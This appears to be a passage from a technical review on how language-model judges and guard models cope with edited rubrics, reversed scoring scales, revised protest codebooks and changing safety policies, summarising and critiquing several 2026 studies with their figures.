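The researchers suggest that a judge is steadier when it can check an answer against something external, such as a source text. The JudgeBench results support this, since that benchmark's answers are objectively right or wrong and its average deficit was the lowest of the five. But on BiGGen-Bench, safety was the second most affected ability even though its criteria are fairly explicit, and reasoning held up well despite being open-ended. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that a proper test would rewrite the rubrics while keeping the tasks fixed.

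If the explanation is right, reversing the scale should cause fewer scoring errors on "under 100 words" than on "well organized", because the judge can count the words. This would not imply that the judge adapts more easily when the owners change the word limit.

### What averaging the two directions achieves

Kim and colleagues propose scoring each answer on both the normal and reversed scales, converting the reversed score to the normal scale, and averaging the two. If a judge gives a summary 4 on the normal scale and the equivalent of 3 on the reversed scale, the summary's final score is 3.5. This takes two calls per answer and requires no change to the model.

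Averaging the two scores doesn't help if the judge ignores the reversal completely. Such a judge gives the same score s both times. Converting the reversed score back gives 6 − s, so the mean is always 3, whatever the answer's quality. Averaging can therefore help only when the judge mostly follows both scales.

Compared with a single normal run, averaging brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench. On the other three benchmarks, the judges picked the better answer more often in 17 of 21 combinations. Most gains were small, but one of the larger ones raised gpt-oss-120B's accuracy on RewardBench from 85.2% to 88.5%.

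But averaging two runs in the same direction can also improve scores, because it reduces random variation and allows half points, which break ties. To separate these effects, the researchers compared a mixed pair (one normal run and one reversed) with two normal runs and with two reversed runs, using the four open judges on all five benchmarks. The mixed pair was clearly better than two normal runs in four of the 20 combinations of judge and benchmark, and clearly worse in two. It was never clearly better than two reversed runs. The case for mixing directions to improve accuracy is therefore weak.

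On RewardBench, Gemma-4-31B's mixed pair was 2.84 percentage points more accurate than two normal runs but only 0.19 points more accurate than two reversed ones, so the reversed scale alone was about 2.65 points more accurate than the normal scale. If Gemma had often mistaken 5 for the best score on the reversed scale, its accuracy should have fallen. It may have used more of the reversed scale and so produced fewer ties, which the researchers gave half credit. A large deficit doesn't necessarily mean that the reversed verdicts are the wrong ones.

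Averaging is better justified when the choice of direction would otherwise decide a ranking. Kim and colleagues compared each judge's rankings of four systems on BiGGen-Bench under the original and reversed scales, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. It was 1 for five judges, 0.667 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.286 for GPT-4o-mini. For most judges, reversing the scale changed individual scores but not the ranking, although a test with only four systems would miss small shifts.

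### How this differs from editing a definition

Reversing the scale changes how the judge reports its verdict but not what the criterion means. An excellent summary is still excellent, so no answer is discordant once the researchers convert the scores. Redefining "concise" keeps the same scale but changes which answers deserve high scores.

Suppose the owners of the "concise" rubric use a five-point scale, and the 300-word answer deserves a 5 under the new definition. A judge that still marks it down for length gives it a 2. On the reversed scale, the same judge gives it a 4, which converts to a 2 on the original scale. Flip agreement is perfect and the deficit is zero, even though the judge applied the old definition both times. Averaging the two scores also gives 2, because both runs contain the same mistake.

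A judge can also have a large deficit and still follow the new definition well, especially if the rubric only asks for a pass or a fail. The deficits therefore can't be used to estimate how often judges will miss an edit to a criterion. They show only that redefining a familiar scale can change recent judges' verdicts, even when the new definition is in the prompt and nothing else about the task has changed.

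The results apply most directly to edits that reverse a scale, such as replacing a safety score, where 5 is safest, with a risk score, where 5 is most dangerous. The new name would give the judge a clue that Kim and colleagues' reversed rubrics lacked, so the judge might score more accurately. Even so, keeping 5 as the best score is safer unless the team needs the reversed scale.

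## A protest codebook revised between 2021 and 2024

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut that collects data on protests in the United States, narrowed its definition of a protest between 2021 and 2024. It made the change for its own reasons, unlike reversed criteria and reversed scales, which nobody would adopt outside an experiment. In 2026, researchers had three recent models label the same 3,249 texts under both editions of the codebook. This appears to be the closest published test of a real rubric edit, although the models labelled news reports instead of grading answers.

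### A familiar word and its written definition

Social scientists who turn texts into data write a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives rules for labeling difficult cases. A language model that labels texts using a codebook in its prompt is a judge, and the codebook is its rubric.

Political scientists distinguish a background concept from the definition a particular study adopts. The background concept is the broad set of meanings people associate with a word such as "protest". A judge's prior reading corresponds to the background concept.

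Halterman and Keith (2024) show in *Codebook LLMs* that definitions of "protest" differ widely. The consortium counts rallies in support of a person or an issue as protests. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy, and a dataset on political violence in Pakistan leaves out all nonviolent protests. A model that used the everyday sense of "protest" would produce the same data for all three projects, and most of that data would fit no more than one project's definition.

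A written definition can also leave out things its first users knew. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, describe a codebook for classifying statements about European Council summits. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43. The first team had probably settled on conventions it never wrote down, and a model has no access to those either.

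Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, distinguish between errors caused by an incomplete definition and errors in applying a complete one. A better model reduces only the errors in applying the definition.

### The elephant rule

In a 2024 paper, Halterman and Keith proposed seven tests of whether a model follows a codebook. They ran the three most relevant on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the Pakistan codebook, which has 12 categories such as riot, assassination and terrorism.

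In one test, the researchers add an arbitrary exclusion to a category: "This category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant." They add a sentence supporting elephants to the news report, then try every combination of original and altered text.

| Codebook entry | News report | Does the category apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Yes |
| Original | Mentions elephants | Yes |
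| Excludes elephants | Original | Yes |
| Excludes elephants | Mentions elephants | No |

A model passes only if it gets all four rows right. A model that ignores the exclusion and labels the report as usual will fail the last row. One that reacts to any mention of elephants will fail the second or third. The ordinary idea of a riot doesn't involve elephants, so a model can pass only by using the rule it was given.

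Both models did poorly on the elephant test, but some of their failures must be ordinary mistakes, because a model that misclassifies the original report fails the test however it handles the elephants. Such misclassifications were common. On the whole set of reports, Llama had an F1 of 0.57 and Mistral 0.53. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of a category's texts a model finds with how often it is right when it uses the label.

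Mistral also failed to apply exclusions already in the codebooks. It gave the label "welfare" to a party manifesto passage about more money for education, with "education" only as an alternative, although the welfare entry excludes education.

The other two tests change the names of the categories. In one, the researchers replaced names like "riot" with uninformative ones like "LABEL_1". In the other, they swapped the names so that each one headed the definition of a different category. In both tests, the correct answer is the name now above the matching definition. Both models did worse with either change.

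Finally, the researchers removed parts of the codebook to see which ones Mistral needed. Most removals lowered its score. But once they had cut each entry down to a name and a one-sentence definition, also deleting the definition raised the score. Mistral apparently did better with the meaning it already associated with a word like "riot" than with the one-sentence definition. The complete codebook, with its clarifications and examples, still gave better results than the names alone, so Mistral did benefit from the text. The result comes from one model and one dataset.

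### When the name contradicts the definition

Later experiments repeated the name tests on more models. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) used a codebook with 15 types of political action that one party directs at another. The codebook's rules can assign an action to a different type from the one its wording suggests. An activist who announces a hunger strike is coded as making a threat, one who stages it as protesting, and one who ends it after negotiations as yielding.

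Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did better with more of the codebook. Their average F1 was 0.457 with only the category names, 0.574 with short definitions and 0.633 with added examples and rules for borderline cases. The researchers then changed the category names on a subset of 312 texts. The first score column in the table gives accuracy and the other two give F1, so small differences between the accuracy and F1 scores mean little.

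| Prompt | Original names | Neutral names | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Full codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Full codebook, reasoning first | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| Relevant parts of the codebook only | 0.633 | 0.522 | 0.191 |

The models lost some accuracy with neutral names but could still label most texts from the definitions, whereas no method reached 0.20 with swapped names. An unfamiliar name therefore hurt performance much less than a familiar one with a new meaning. This strengthens the case for renaming the "concise" criterion to something like "no repetition" when its definition changes.

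He and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the swapped prompts, however. The names above the definitions were changed, but the instructions, some definitions and the sample outputs still used the original names. The prompts therefore used "protest" in two senses, so the low scores can't be attributed entirely to the word's everyday meaning.

A low score also doesn't show what the model answered instead. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, sorted models' answers by whether they matched the definition's new name, the text's original label or neither. They tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, with ten rearrangements of the names. They also tested Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, on 200 texts from each dataset, with one rearrangement.

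| Texts | Model | New name | Original label | Another label or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | Mistral-7B | 10.75% | 55.80% | 33.45% |
| US protests | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Mistral-7B | 12.87% | 20.93% | 66.20% |
| Violence in Pakistan | Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% |
| Party manifestos | Mistral-7B | 3.24% | 30.25% | 66.51% |
| Party manifestos | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

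The US protest texts are weaker evidence than the manifestos, because about 64% of them have the original label "protest". A model that always answered "protest" would have matched the original labels more often than Mistral did. The manifestos have 49 labels, and none of them dominates. Mistral gave the original label to 30.25% of manifesto passages and the new label to 3.24%, when picking at random would have matched either one about 2% of the time. Llama never gave the new label. For both models, including the larger one, the ordinary meaning of a label's name clearly mattered more than the definition under it.

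Mishra and colleagues also tested a situation that rubric owners may well create by accident. They rearranged all the definitions but added examples to the prompt that were still labelled with the original names. Mistral's F1 was only 0.021 to 0.025, but it rose to between 0.485 and 0.704 when they relabelled the same examples to match the rearranged definitions. In a milder version with Llama-3.3-70B, they swapped only "protest" and "rally", and relabelling the examples raised F1 from 0.279 to 0.597.

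This directly supports the earlier advice to regrade old examples after an edit, which had rested on inference from other tasks. But the examples were the labelled texts most similar to the one being classified, so a model could do well by copying their most common label. In tests with the original names on two datasets, a simple vote among the examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that came from adding them. A judge with regraded examples may therefore judge similar answers correctly without having adopted the new definition, and may revert to its usual standard on an answer unlike any of the examples.

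Swapping category names is also a far harsher test than revising a codebook. A swap reassigns the names among unchanged categories, whereas a revision usually keeps a category's name and changes which cases it covers.

### Definition sensitivity and the paraphrase floor

In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) kept the concepts' names and replaced only their definitions. They collected five published definitions of protest and four each of assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news.

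Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the texts. For each definition, each model answered INCLUDE if the text fitted it, EXCLUDE if it didn't, and INDETERMINATE if the text lacked a fact that the definition required, such as the size of a crowd. Everything else in the prompt stayed the same.

One text describes about a dozen people outside a high school who want a school board member to resign. A definition from the conflict database ACLED requires at least three participants, while one from the Mass Mobilization project requires at least 50. All three models included the text under the ACLED definition and excluded it under the Mass Mobilization one.

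The researchers begin with the disagreement rate between two prompts:

disagreement rate = texts with different labels under the two prompts / texts labelled under both

They then average this rate over two sets of pairs:

definition sensitivity = average disagreement rate over all pairs of competing definitions

paraphrase floor = average disagreement rate over pairs of wordings of the same definition

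The five definitions of protest make ten pairs, and the four definitions of each other concept make six. To measure the floor, the researchers reworded seven of the 25 definitions twice each without changing what they required. If definition sensitivity is no higher than the floor, the model may be relying on its own idea of the concept.

The table gives definition sensitivity first and the paraphrase floor second, both as percentages of texts.

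| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5 / 5.6 | 44.1 / 8.7 | 47.1 / 12.0 |
| Assassination | 53.7 / 11.7 | 40.3 / 15.2 | 48.6 / 12.1 |
| Terrorism | 41.1 / 13.8 | 22.1 / 10.9 | 38.8 / 13.9 |
| Hate speech | 3.4 / 1.6 | 5.0 / 2.2 | 2.9 / 1.4 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9 / 7.6 | 30.4 / 11.8 | 21.0 / 11.8 |
| Fake news | 17.2 / 9.7 | 14.3 / 4.9 | 61.0 / 22.2 |

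Sensitivity is 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor in all 18 cases, so these models were doing more than applying one fixed idea of each concept. The results differ sharply from those with the swapped names, but the models here are newer and larger and the task is gentler, and no experiment separates the effects of these differences.

Sensitivity for hate speech is low partly because the models found almost none of it. No model labeled more than 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, so few labels could change.

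The highest figure, Sonnet's 61.0% for fake news, is mostly an artefact. The texts were single-sentence claims without the facts about a news outlet that some definitions require. Sonnet received them in batches of up to 50 and tended to give every text in a batch the same label. When the researchers reran one batch with an identical prompt, all 50 labels changed from INDETERMINATE to EXCLUDE.

Like the flip rate in the health-advice experiment, definition sensitivity counts any changed label, whether or not the change is correct. The researchers separately asked the models what each definition required, without giving them a text to label. On the protest and assassination prompts, each model answered 48 or 49 of 50 questions correctly, so labelling errors probably don't come from misunderstanding the definitions.

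### The 2024 edition drops labour strikes

Two of the five protest definitions are the consortium's own, one from 2021 and one from 2024. According to Mamaev and colleagues, the 2024 edition no longer covers labour strikes or strikers' pickets.

One text in the sample describes dozens of nurses picketing a hospital at the start of a strike over staffing and pay. The picket counts as a protest under the 2021 edition but not under the 2024 edition, so the text is a discordant item, and an INCLUDE under the 2024 edition would be an old-rule verdict. All three models included the text under the 2021 edition and excluded it under the 2024 edition, and each cited the rule on workers' pickets as the reason for the exclusion.

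The strike rule resembles the elephant test, since both add an exclusion that depends on something visible in the text, but it is easier to accept because readers can see a reason for it. It still conflicts with a broad idea of protest, including the one used elsewhere by the consortium. Its *Coding Guidelines 2.0 (2021-2024)* use "protest" as shorthand for a range of actions that includes sickouts and walkouts, and the general description on its website still lists strikes. A team that pasted that description next to the 2024 definition would give its judge two different scopes for "protest".

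Each prompt contained only one edition, so the models could not have copied the old rule from the prompt. The table shows the results for all 3,249 texts.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCLUDE, 2021 edition | 68.6% | 66.1% | 72.0% |
| INCLUDE, 2024 edition | 61.3% | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Change in percentage points | −7.3 | −8.5 | −1.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | −8.5 to −6.1 | −9.7 to −7.3 | −3.4 to −0.1 |
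| Texts with the same label both times | 90.3% | 87.0% | 79.7% |
| Moved from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE | 264 | 284 | 309 |
| Moved from EXCLUDE to INCLUDE | 10 | 8 | 14 |

A narrower definition should move texts out of the category, and at least 95% of each model's changes between INCLUDE and EXCLUDE were from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE. A model that applied the same definition of protest throughout would not have shown this pattern. The revision therefore affected how all three models labeled texts, even though it kept the category's familiar name and changed only part of the rule.

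Sonnet's drop of 1.7 points, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero, understates how much its labels changed. Sonnet moved 309 texts from INCLUDE to EXCLUDE, more than either of the other models, and 14 the other way. That is a net loss of 295 texts, but the number labelled INCLUDE fell by only about 55. So about 240 more texts must have moved from INDETERMINATE to INCLUDE than the other way. The same calculation gives about 17 for Gemma and none for Qwen.

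Sonnet's switches from undecided to protest seem more likely to come from its inconsistency than from the 2024 edition. If the edition only narrowed the definition, it gave no reason for such switches, and if it clarified some other point, Gemma and Qwen should have shifted similarly. When the researchers repeated some of Sonnet's batches, 5.0% of its labels on protest texts changed. Sonnet also tended to give a whole batch one label in the fake news test, which suggests that such changes need not cancel out. A team that checked only the overall pass rate after an edit could therefore badly misjudge how its judge had responded.

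The researchers used the same logic to check two definitions of assassination that differed only in that one required the target to die. Every text that met the stricter definition should therefore also have met the broader one. Depending on the model, this held for 90.4% to 95.5% of the texts included under the stricter definition. For the rest, the model's two answers contradicted each other, whatever the correct label was. This check doesn't require an expert, but it finds only some errors, since a model that ignored whether the target died would pass on every text.

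### Rewording as a rival explanation

The large gaps between definition sensitivity and the paraphrase floor are averages over definitions from different projects, some of which have little in common, so they don't apply to the revision. The consortium's two editions are the closest pair of protest definitions, and the share of labels that changed between them is much nearer to the floor.

| Share of protest labels that changed | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
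|---|---|---|---|
| From the 2021 to the 2024 edition | 9.7% | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Between wordings of the ACLED definition | 6.2% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Between wordings of the Mass Mobilization definition | 5.1% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

The researchers did not paraphrase either of the consortium's editions, so the floor also comes from other definitions. Rewording the ACLED definition changed more than twice as many of Sonnet's labels as rewording the Mass Mobilization one, so the floor for one definition is a poor estimate of the floor for another. If a paraphrase of the 2021 edition changed 15% of Sonnet's labels, the revision would have added only about five percentage points.

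The direction of the changes is better evidence than their number. 264 texts changed one way and 10 the other, which is far too lopsided for random variation. But a paraphrase that happened to sound stricter could also move labels mostly one way, and the paper doesn't report which way the paraphrases moved them. The explanations for the nurses' picket point to the strike rule, but the researchers picked that text as an illustration.

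They could have tested this more precisely. Before the main labelling, they registered a plan to calculate a separate disagreement rate for each feature on which two definitions conflict, but they reported the overall rate instead, so readers can't tell how many of Gemma's 264 texts were about strikes. If nearly all were, rewording would be an implausible explanation, but if only half were, the other half would still need to be explained.

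### No expert labels for either edition

More importantly, no expert labelled the 3,249 texts under the two editions, so the published results don't show how closely Gemma followed the revision. The 90.3% of texts on which Gemma kept its label include ordinary marches, which are protests under both editions, and may also include strikes that Gemma should have moved. Even if Gemma was right to move all 264 texts, its accuracy depends on how many texts in the sample the new edition excludes and the old one does not. If there were 280, Gemma followed the revision almost perfectly. If there were 500, it still applied the old rule to nearly half of them.

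The three models moved similar numbers of texts, between 264 and 309, which is mildly reassuring. It would be more so if the paper reported how many of the texts were the same. Even then, all three models could misclassify the same kind of text, such as reports that describe a picket without using the word "strike".

The researchers deliberately included borderline texts, among them labour actions, so the revision could change more labels than it would in an ordinary sample. That is a sensible way to test whether a model reacts to an edit, but it means the drop of 7 or 8 points does not predict how much the revision would change the consortium's own data.

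Tai and Li did have human labels. They revised two published codebooks, one of them the Pakistan codebook, for use with Llama-3.3-70B. Their method starts with the categories the model gets wrong most often. For government attacks on civilians, for example, the model was right 85% of the time when it used the label but found only 46% of the cases. They read several of the misclassified texts and decided whether the error came from the model, the human label, the codebook's wording or a question the codebook had never settled. They rewrote an entry only if the same fault in its wording kept recurring.

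The researchers changed one entry at a time, kept the model and the rest of the prompt fixed, and scored each version on texts they had not used to diagnose the errors, including 1,045 reports from Pakistan. In both codebooks, the revisions reduced the errors they were meant to fix. Some revisions also helped a second model, Gemma, while others helped only one of the two models. Wording that gets one model to follow a criterion may therefore not help much when another model replaces it as judge.

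However, the human labels stayed the same, because the revisions clarified the rules without changing which answers were right. There were therefore no discordant items, and a model could improve without changing any answer it already had right. The consortium's revision, by contrast, should change many labels, but there is no record of which ones.

Expert labels would not settle the correct code for every text either. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 models do the same with identical codebooks. Most of the models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the human coders about as often as the coders agreed with one another. The models also tended to disagree on the same texts as the coders, and clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement within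 both groups.

This agreement doesn't prove that the models were following the codebooks, but the shared disagreements suggest that some verdicts that seem to follow the old rule will reflect disagreement about what the new rule means. If off-duty nurses and their neighbours rally in support of striking colleagues, two experts could reasonably disagree about whether the 2024 edition excludes the event. An INCLUDE verdict on that text would be weak evidence of whether the judge was still applying the 2021 edition.

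## Judges trained on one set of rules

The models that relabelled the protest texts were general-purpose, and nobody had trained them on either edition of the codebook. Some judges get extra training on graded examples, usually to make them faster or more accurate, and this could make them keep applying the rules behind those grades. Most of the recent evidence concerns guard models, which judge whether a message, an image or an AI agent's behaviour breaks a safety policy. Many of them, like OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, read the policy from the prompt.

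### Deleting the one rule that a message breaks

*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took unsafe messages and, for each one, deleted from the policy only the rules that the message broke. Suppose a shop forbids its chatbot to quote competitors' prices, and a reply breaks only that rule. If the shop deletes the rule, the correct verdict on the reply changes from "unsafe" to "safe". A judge that still answers "unsafe" has given the verdict that was correct under the old rules.

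| Judge | Verdicts that correctly changed to "safe" |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% |

The two Qwen models are general-purpose. DynaGuard, a specialised guard model, did much worse than the others, even though its developers trained it to check conversations against rules supplied by the user.

When the researchers also removed the whole policy, all three judges called almost everything safe, which suggests that DynaGuard was not flagging messages for their content alone. It seems to have needed some rules in the prompt, but not necessarily the one the message broke. It may have applied another rule too broadly, or learned in training that a suspicious message beside a list of rules is usually a violation.

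Some of the "unsafe" verdicts may have been right. The test messages seem to come from DynaBench, a dataset published with DynaGuard, and DynaBench's policies average 13.8 rules each. If a message broke a second rule that its label didn't mention, deleting the first rule would not make it safe.

Li and colleagues do not report the sample size, or whether the percentages cover all the unsafe messages or only those that the judge flagged before the deletion. Their accuracy and F1 scores on a modified version of DynaBench allow a rough estimate of how many violations each judge caught:

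violations caught = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

Qwen3-4B made about 201 errors on 543 messages and had an F1 of 0.269, which implies that it caught about 37 violations. By the same calculation, its thinking version caught about 117 and DynaGuard-8B about 100. If the deletion test used the same messages, far more than 37 of them were unsafe, and Qwen3-4B had flagged too few to change its verdict on 64% of the unsafe ones. The percentages therefore probably cover only the messages that each judge had flagged, so the judges were scored on different sets of messages. The difference between Qwen3-4B and DynaGuard is still too large to be chance.

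### Why one specialised model is not enough

Li and colleagues compared DynaGuard with a general-purpose model half its size and concluded that specialised training had weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about a policy. But the difference could also come from the underlying models. To show that the training was responsible, they would have to compare DynaGuard with the same model before that training. Even that comparison would show only what one training set did to one model.

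The results of their second test are less clear. For 2,000 messages from another set, GuardSet-X, they shuffled the order of the rules, which should not change any verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.60% | 72.83% | 79.64% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 77.25% | 77.68% | 89.13% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.70% | 67.07% | 65.66% |
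| DynaGuard-8B | 81.65% | 74.23% | 86.73% |

DynaGuard lost the most accuracy, which the researchers take as further evidence of damage from training. But it changed its verdict on fewer messages than Qwen3-4B did, and it was still slightly more accurate than Qwen3-4B after the shuffle. GuardReasoner-3B, another specialised guard model, became more accurate, which is hard to explain as dependence on a familiar order.

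The researchers also cite the large standard deviations in the last column as a sign that verdicts change arbitrarily. These deviations add no information beyond the averages, because each message either kept its verdict or did not, and the average of a yes-or-no measure determines its standard deviation.

### Training the same model on a single policy

In 2024, before these guard models appeared, *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* concluded that fine-tuning a judge on one task turns it into a "task-specific classifier". Part of the evidence was that a classifier built on DeBERTa, an older kind of model that does not write text, performed about as well as fine-tuned language models. This shows that a judge can do well on such a task without following written instructions, but not that the language models had stopped following them.

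The paper also proposes sending GPT-4 the half of the cases in which the judge's confidence is lowest. After a rubric edit, this would catch a verdict based on the old rules only if the judge's confidence in it was low, and long training on the old labels could make that confidence high.

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the before-and-after comparison that the DynaGuard result lacks, though with images, in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model that reads images and text, on one policy and tested it on five. The policies range from L1, under which every test image counts as safe, to L5, which forbids even a picture of a kiss. Scores are accuracy for L1 and F1 for the other four policies.

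| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.46 | 20.59 | 37.36 | 70.87 | 70.34 |
| Supervised, on L4 | 62.71 | 14.55 | 41.03 | 73.68 | 58.41 |
| Supervised, on L5 | 40.68 | 19.18 | 40.96 | 73.02 | 84.35 |
| Reinforcement learning, on L4 | 43.22 | 19.18 | 38.64 | 75.20 | 73.61 |
| Reinforcement learning, on L5 | 42.37 | 18.42 | 37.78 | 71.64 | 72.85 |

In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce the labels it is given. After such training on L4, the model did worse under the stricter L5 than it had with no training. A team might see the same drop if it trained a judge on its current policy and then widened what the policy forbids. Training on L5, however, slightly improved the score under L4.

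The L1 column suggests why. Every image is safe under L1, so accuracy there is the share of images that the model passes. Supervised training on L4 raised that share from 47% to 63%, and training on L5 lowered it to 41%. Training seems to have made the model more lenient or more strict in general, even when it applied other policies.

Piao and colleagues describe the effect more strongly than these numbers justify. They report "severe accuracy drops" under L1 and L2 after training on L5, but the scores fell by only 6.8 and 1.4 points. Their most dramatic result is a model that scored zero on four policies after supervised training on L1, but every L1 label is "safe", so the model had only one answer to learn. The test also used only about 120 images, and a model that flagged every image would still get an F1 score of about 74 under L5.

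Reinforcement learning changed the scores much less, so the training method matters as well as the policy. A specialised judge can also stop answering the question it is given. When asked to choose how many cars were approaching in a photograph, QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard model, wrote a safety report on the street scene. A judge that does this is unlikely to follow an edited definition closely, regardless of what it learned from its labels about the old one.

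### Pairing the same content with different rules

A judge can learn to ignore the rules if the same kind of content always gets the same label in training. Several teams have tried to prevent this by showing the model identical content under different rules, so that it has to read the rules to get the label right. Pitis and colleagues did something similar with criteria for essays, and the new guard models use the idea with policies.

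The first step is to keep the content fixed and edit the rules. *SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, describes edits that widen a rule, narrow it, add an exemption or change what counts as evidence. The researchers then relabel the content under the edited rules. Some edits change the label from "unsafe" to "safe" or the reverse, while others leave it unchanged. The unchanged cases keep the model from learning to change its verdict whenever the wording of the rules changes.

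In *SingGuard*, language models propose many of the new rules, and other models check whether the labels follow from those rules. In *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), three models describe what each image contains, for example whether it shows a combat sport, and a majority vote settles disagreements. A short program, rather than a model, then applies the policy to the description and gives the verdict. A policy for general social media allows a photograph of a boxing match, while a policy for schools blocks it, and the researchers can trace the change in label to one line of the rules.

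Their training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from 3,000 labelled examples with the rules in varying order and under varying names, so that it can't rely on a rule's position. In the second, it learns from 1,908 pairs. Each pair contains one image, a policy that blocks it and a policy that permits it. As well as rewarding the right answer to each prompt, the researchers add a penalty that compares the two:

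pair penalty = max(0, m − [s(blocking policy) − s(permitting policy)])

Here s is the model's score for the verdict "unsafe", and m is the smallest acceptable gap between the two scores. Suppose m is 1 and the boxing photograph scores 2.0 under the school policy and 1.7 under the general one. The gap is 0.3, so the penalty is 0.7. To reduce the penalty, the model has to respond to the difference between the policies, because becoming stricter about boxing would raise both scores.

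The penalty alone would not make the verdicts correct, because the model could call the photograph unsafe both times and still have a gap of more than 1. The ordinary training on each answer deals with such errors.

For the "concise" rubric, the 300-word answer without repetition and the 60-word answer with repetition would each supply a pair, because each passes under one definition and fails under the other. The owners would also need answers that get the same label under both definitions, and pairs for other criteria. A judge trained only on this edit might memorize the new rule and keep applying it after the next edit.

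*SingGuard* adds a precaution for judges that give a verdict before explaining it. Its developers noticed that the explanation can become a defence of that first verdict. During reinforcement learning, they therefore reward the final answer but exclude the opening verdict from the update, which gives the model more room to correct itself. This matters for rubric edits because habits learned from the old labels would probably appear in the first verdict.

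### Results under familiar and new policies

Song and colleagues tested their model on images that were not in its training data. Each test pair presents the same image under two policies. The main measure is the share of pairs on which the model gets both verdicts right, averaged over groups of pairs. A model that ignores the policy scores zero. Half of the test uses 16 policies from the first stage of training, and the other half uses 12 policies that were not used in training.

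| Model | Pairs correct, familiar policies | Pairs correct, new policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before training | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| After the first stage | 83.1% | 57.5% |
| After both stages (PolicyShiftGuard-7B) | 73.8% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.7% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.4% | 55.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini had no training on this task, so neither set of policies was familiar to them. Most of the improvement over the original model came from the first stage. The second stage made the model better with new policies but worse with familiar ones, which suits a judge whose rubric will keep changing.

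After the first stage of training, the model's average F1 was 72.9. Further training on the same pairs raised it to 76.9 with the pair penalty and lowered it to 59.2 without the penalty. Giving a judge examples from both sides of a changed boundary is therefore not always enough, and may even do harm if training treats them as unrelated.

Two other results make the gain with new policies look less impressive. A model from an alternative first stage, which did not vary the order and names of the rules, got about 67% of new-policy pairs right, only three points below the full recipe. Gemini was also more accurate than PolicyShiftGuard on individual verdicts under new policies, at 78.3% against 69.9%, though it got fewer pairs right.

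The new policies cover the same seven kinds of risk as the training policies and refer to the same image features. For example, one new policy allows nudity only in medical or educational settings, which a training policy already exempted. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to apply new combinations of known ideas. Rubric edits often require only that, but a team might also add a criterion about something the judge has never had to assess.

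For text, Li and colleagues provide an indirect comparison. They trained a 4-billion-parameter guard model, LPG-4B, on about 40,000 examples, drawing a new list of rules for almost every one. They then modified DynaBench by shuffling the rules for half the messages and, for 30% of the unsafe messages, deleting the rules they violated. LPG-4B's accuracy fell from 73.90% to 72.19%, while DynaGuard-4B, a model of the same size, fell from 71.82% to 59.48%. Varied rule lists may explain the difference, but the models also differ in design and training data. The larger DynaGuard-8B scored 71.82% on the modified set, two messages behind LPG-4B. Li and colleagues do not report how LPG-4B did on the deletion test that DynaGuard-8B failed.

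*SingGuard* reports a smaller gain from its edited rules. Its accuracy under changing policies was 74.15%, compared with 64.65% for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. Models wrote the test rules much as they wrote the training rules, so the result is weaker evidence about edits that people make.

In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested trained judges on each other's data. They built a dataset, AdaptiveSafety, from records of AI agents at work. For some examples, they changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy and kept the record the same. They trained on 10,939 examples and held out 1,000 for testing.

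| Judge | Accuracy on AdaptiveSafety | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 58.90% | 51.93% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.50% | 76.80% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.10% | 80.11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.10% | 83.06% |

Feng and colleagues started from Qwen3Guard-Gen, which its developers had trained on a fixed list of risks. Given DynaBench's rules in the prompt, it caught only 6 of the 267 violations. After training on AdaptiveSafety, it caught 200. A judge trained on one set of rules can evidently learn to apply others, including rules from a collection it did not train on.

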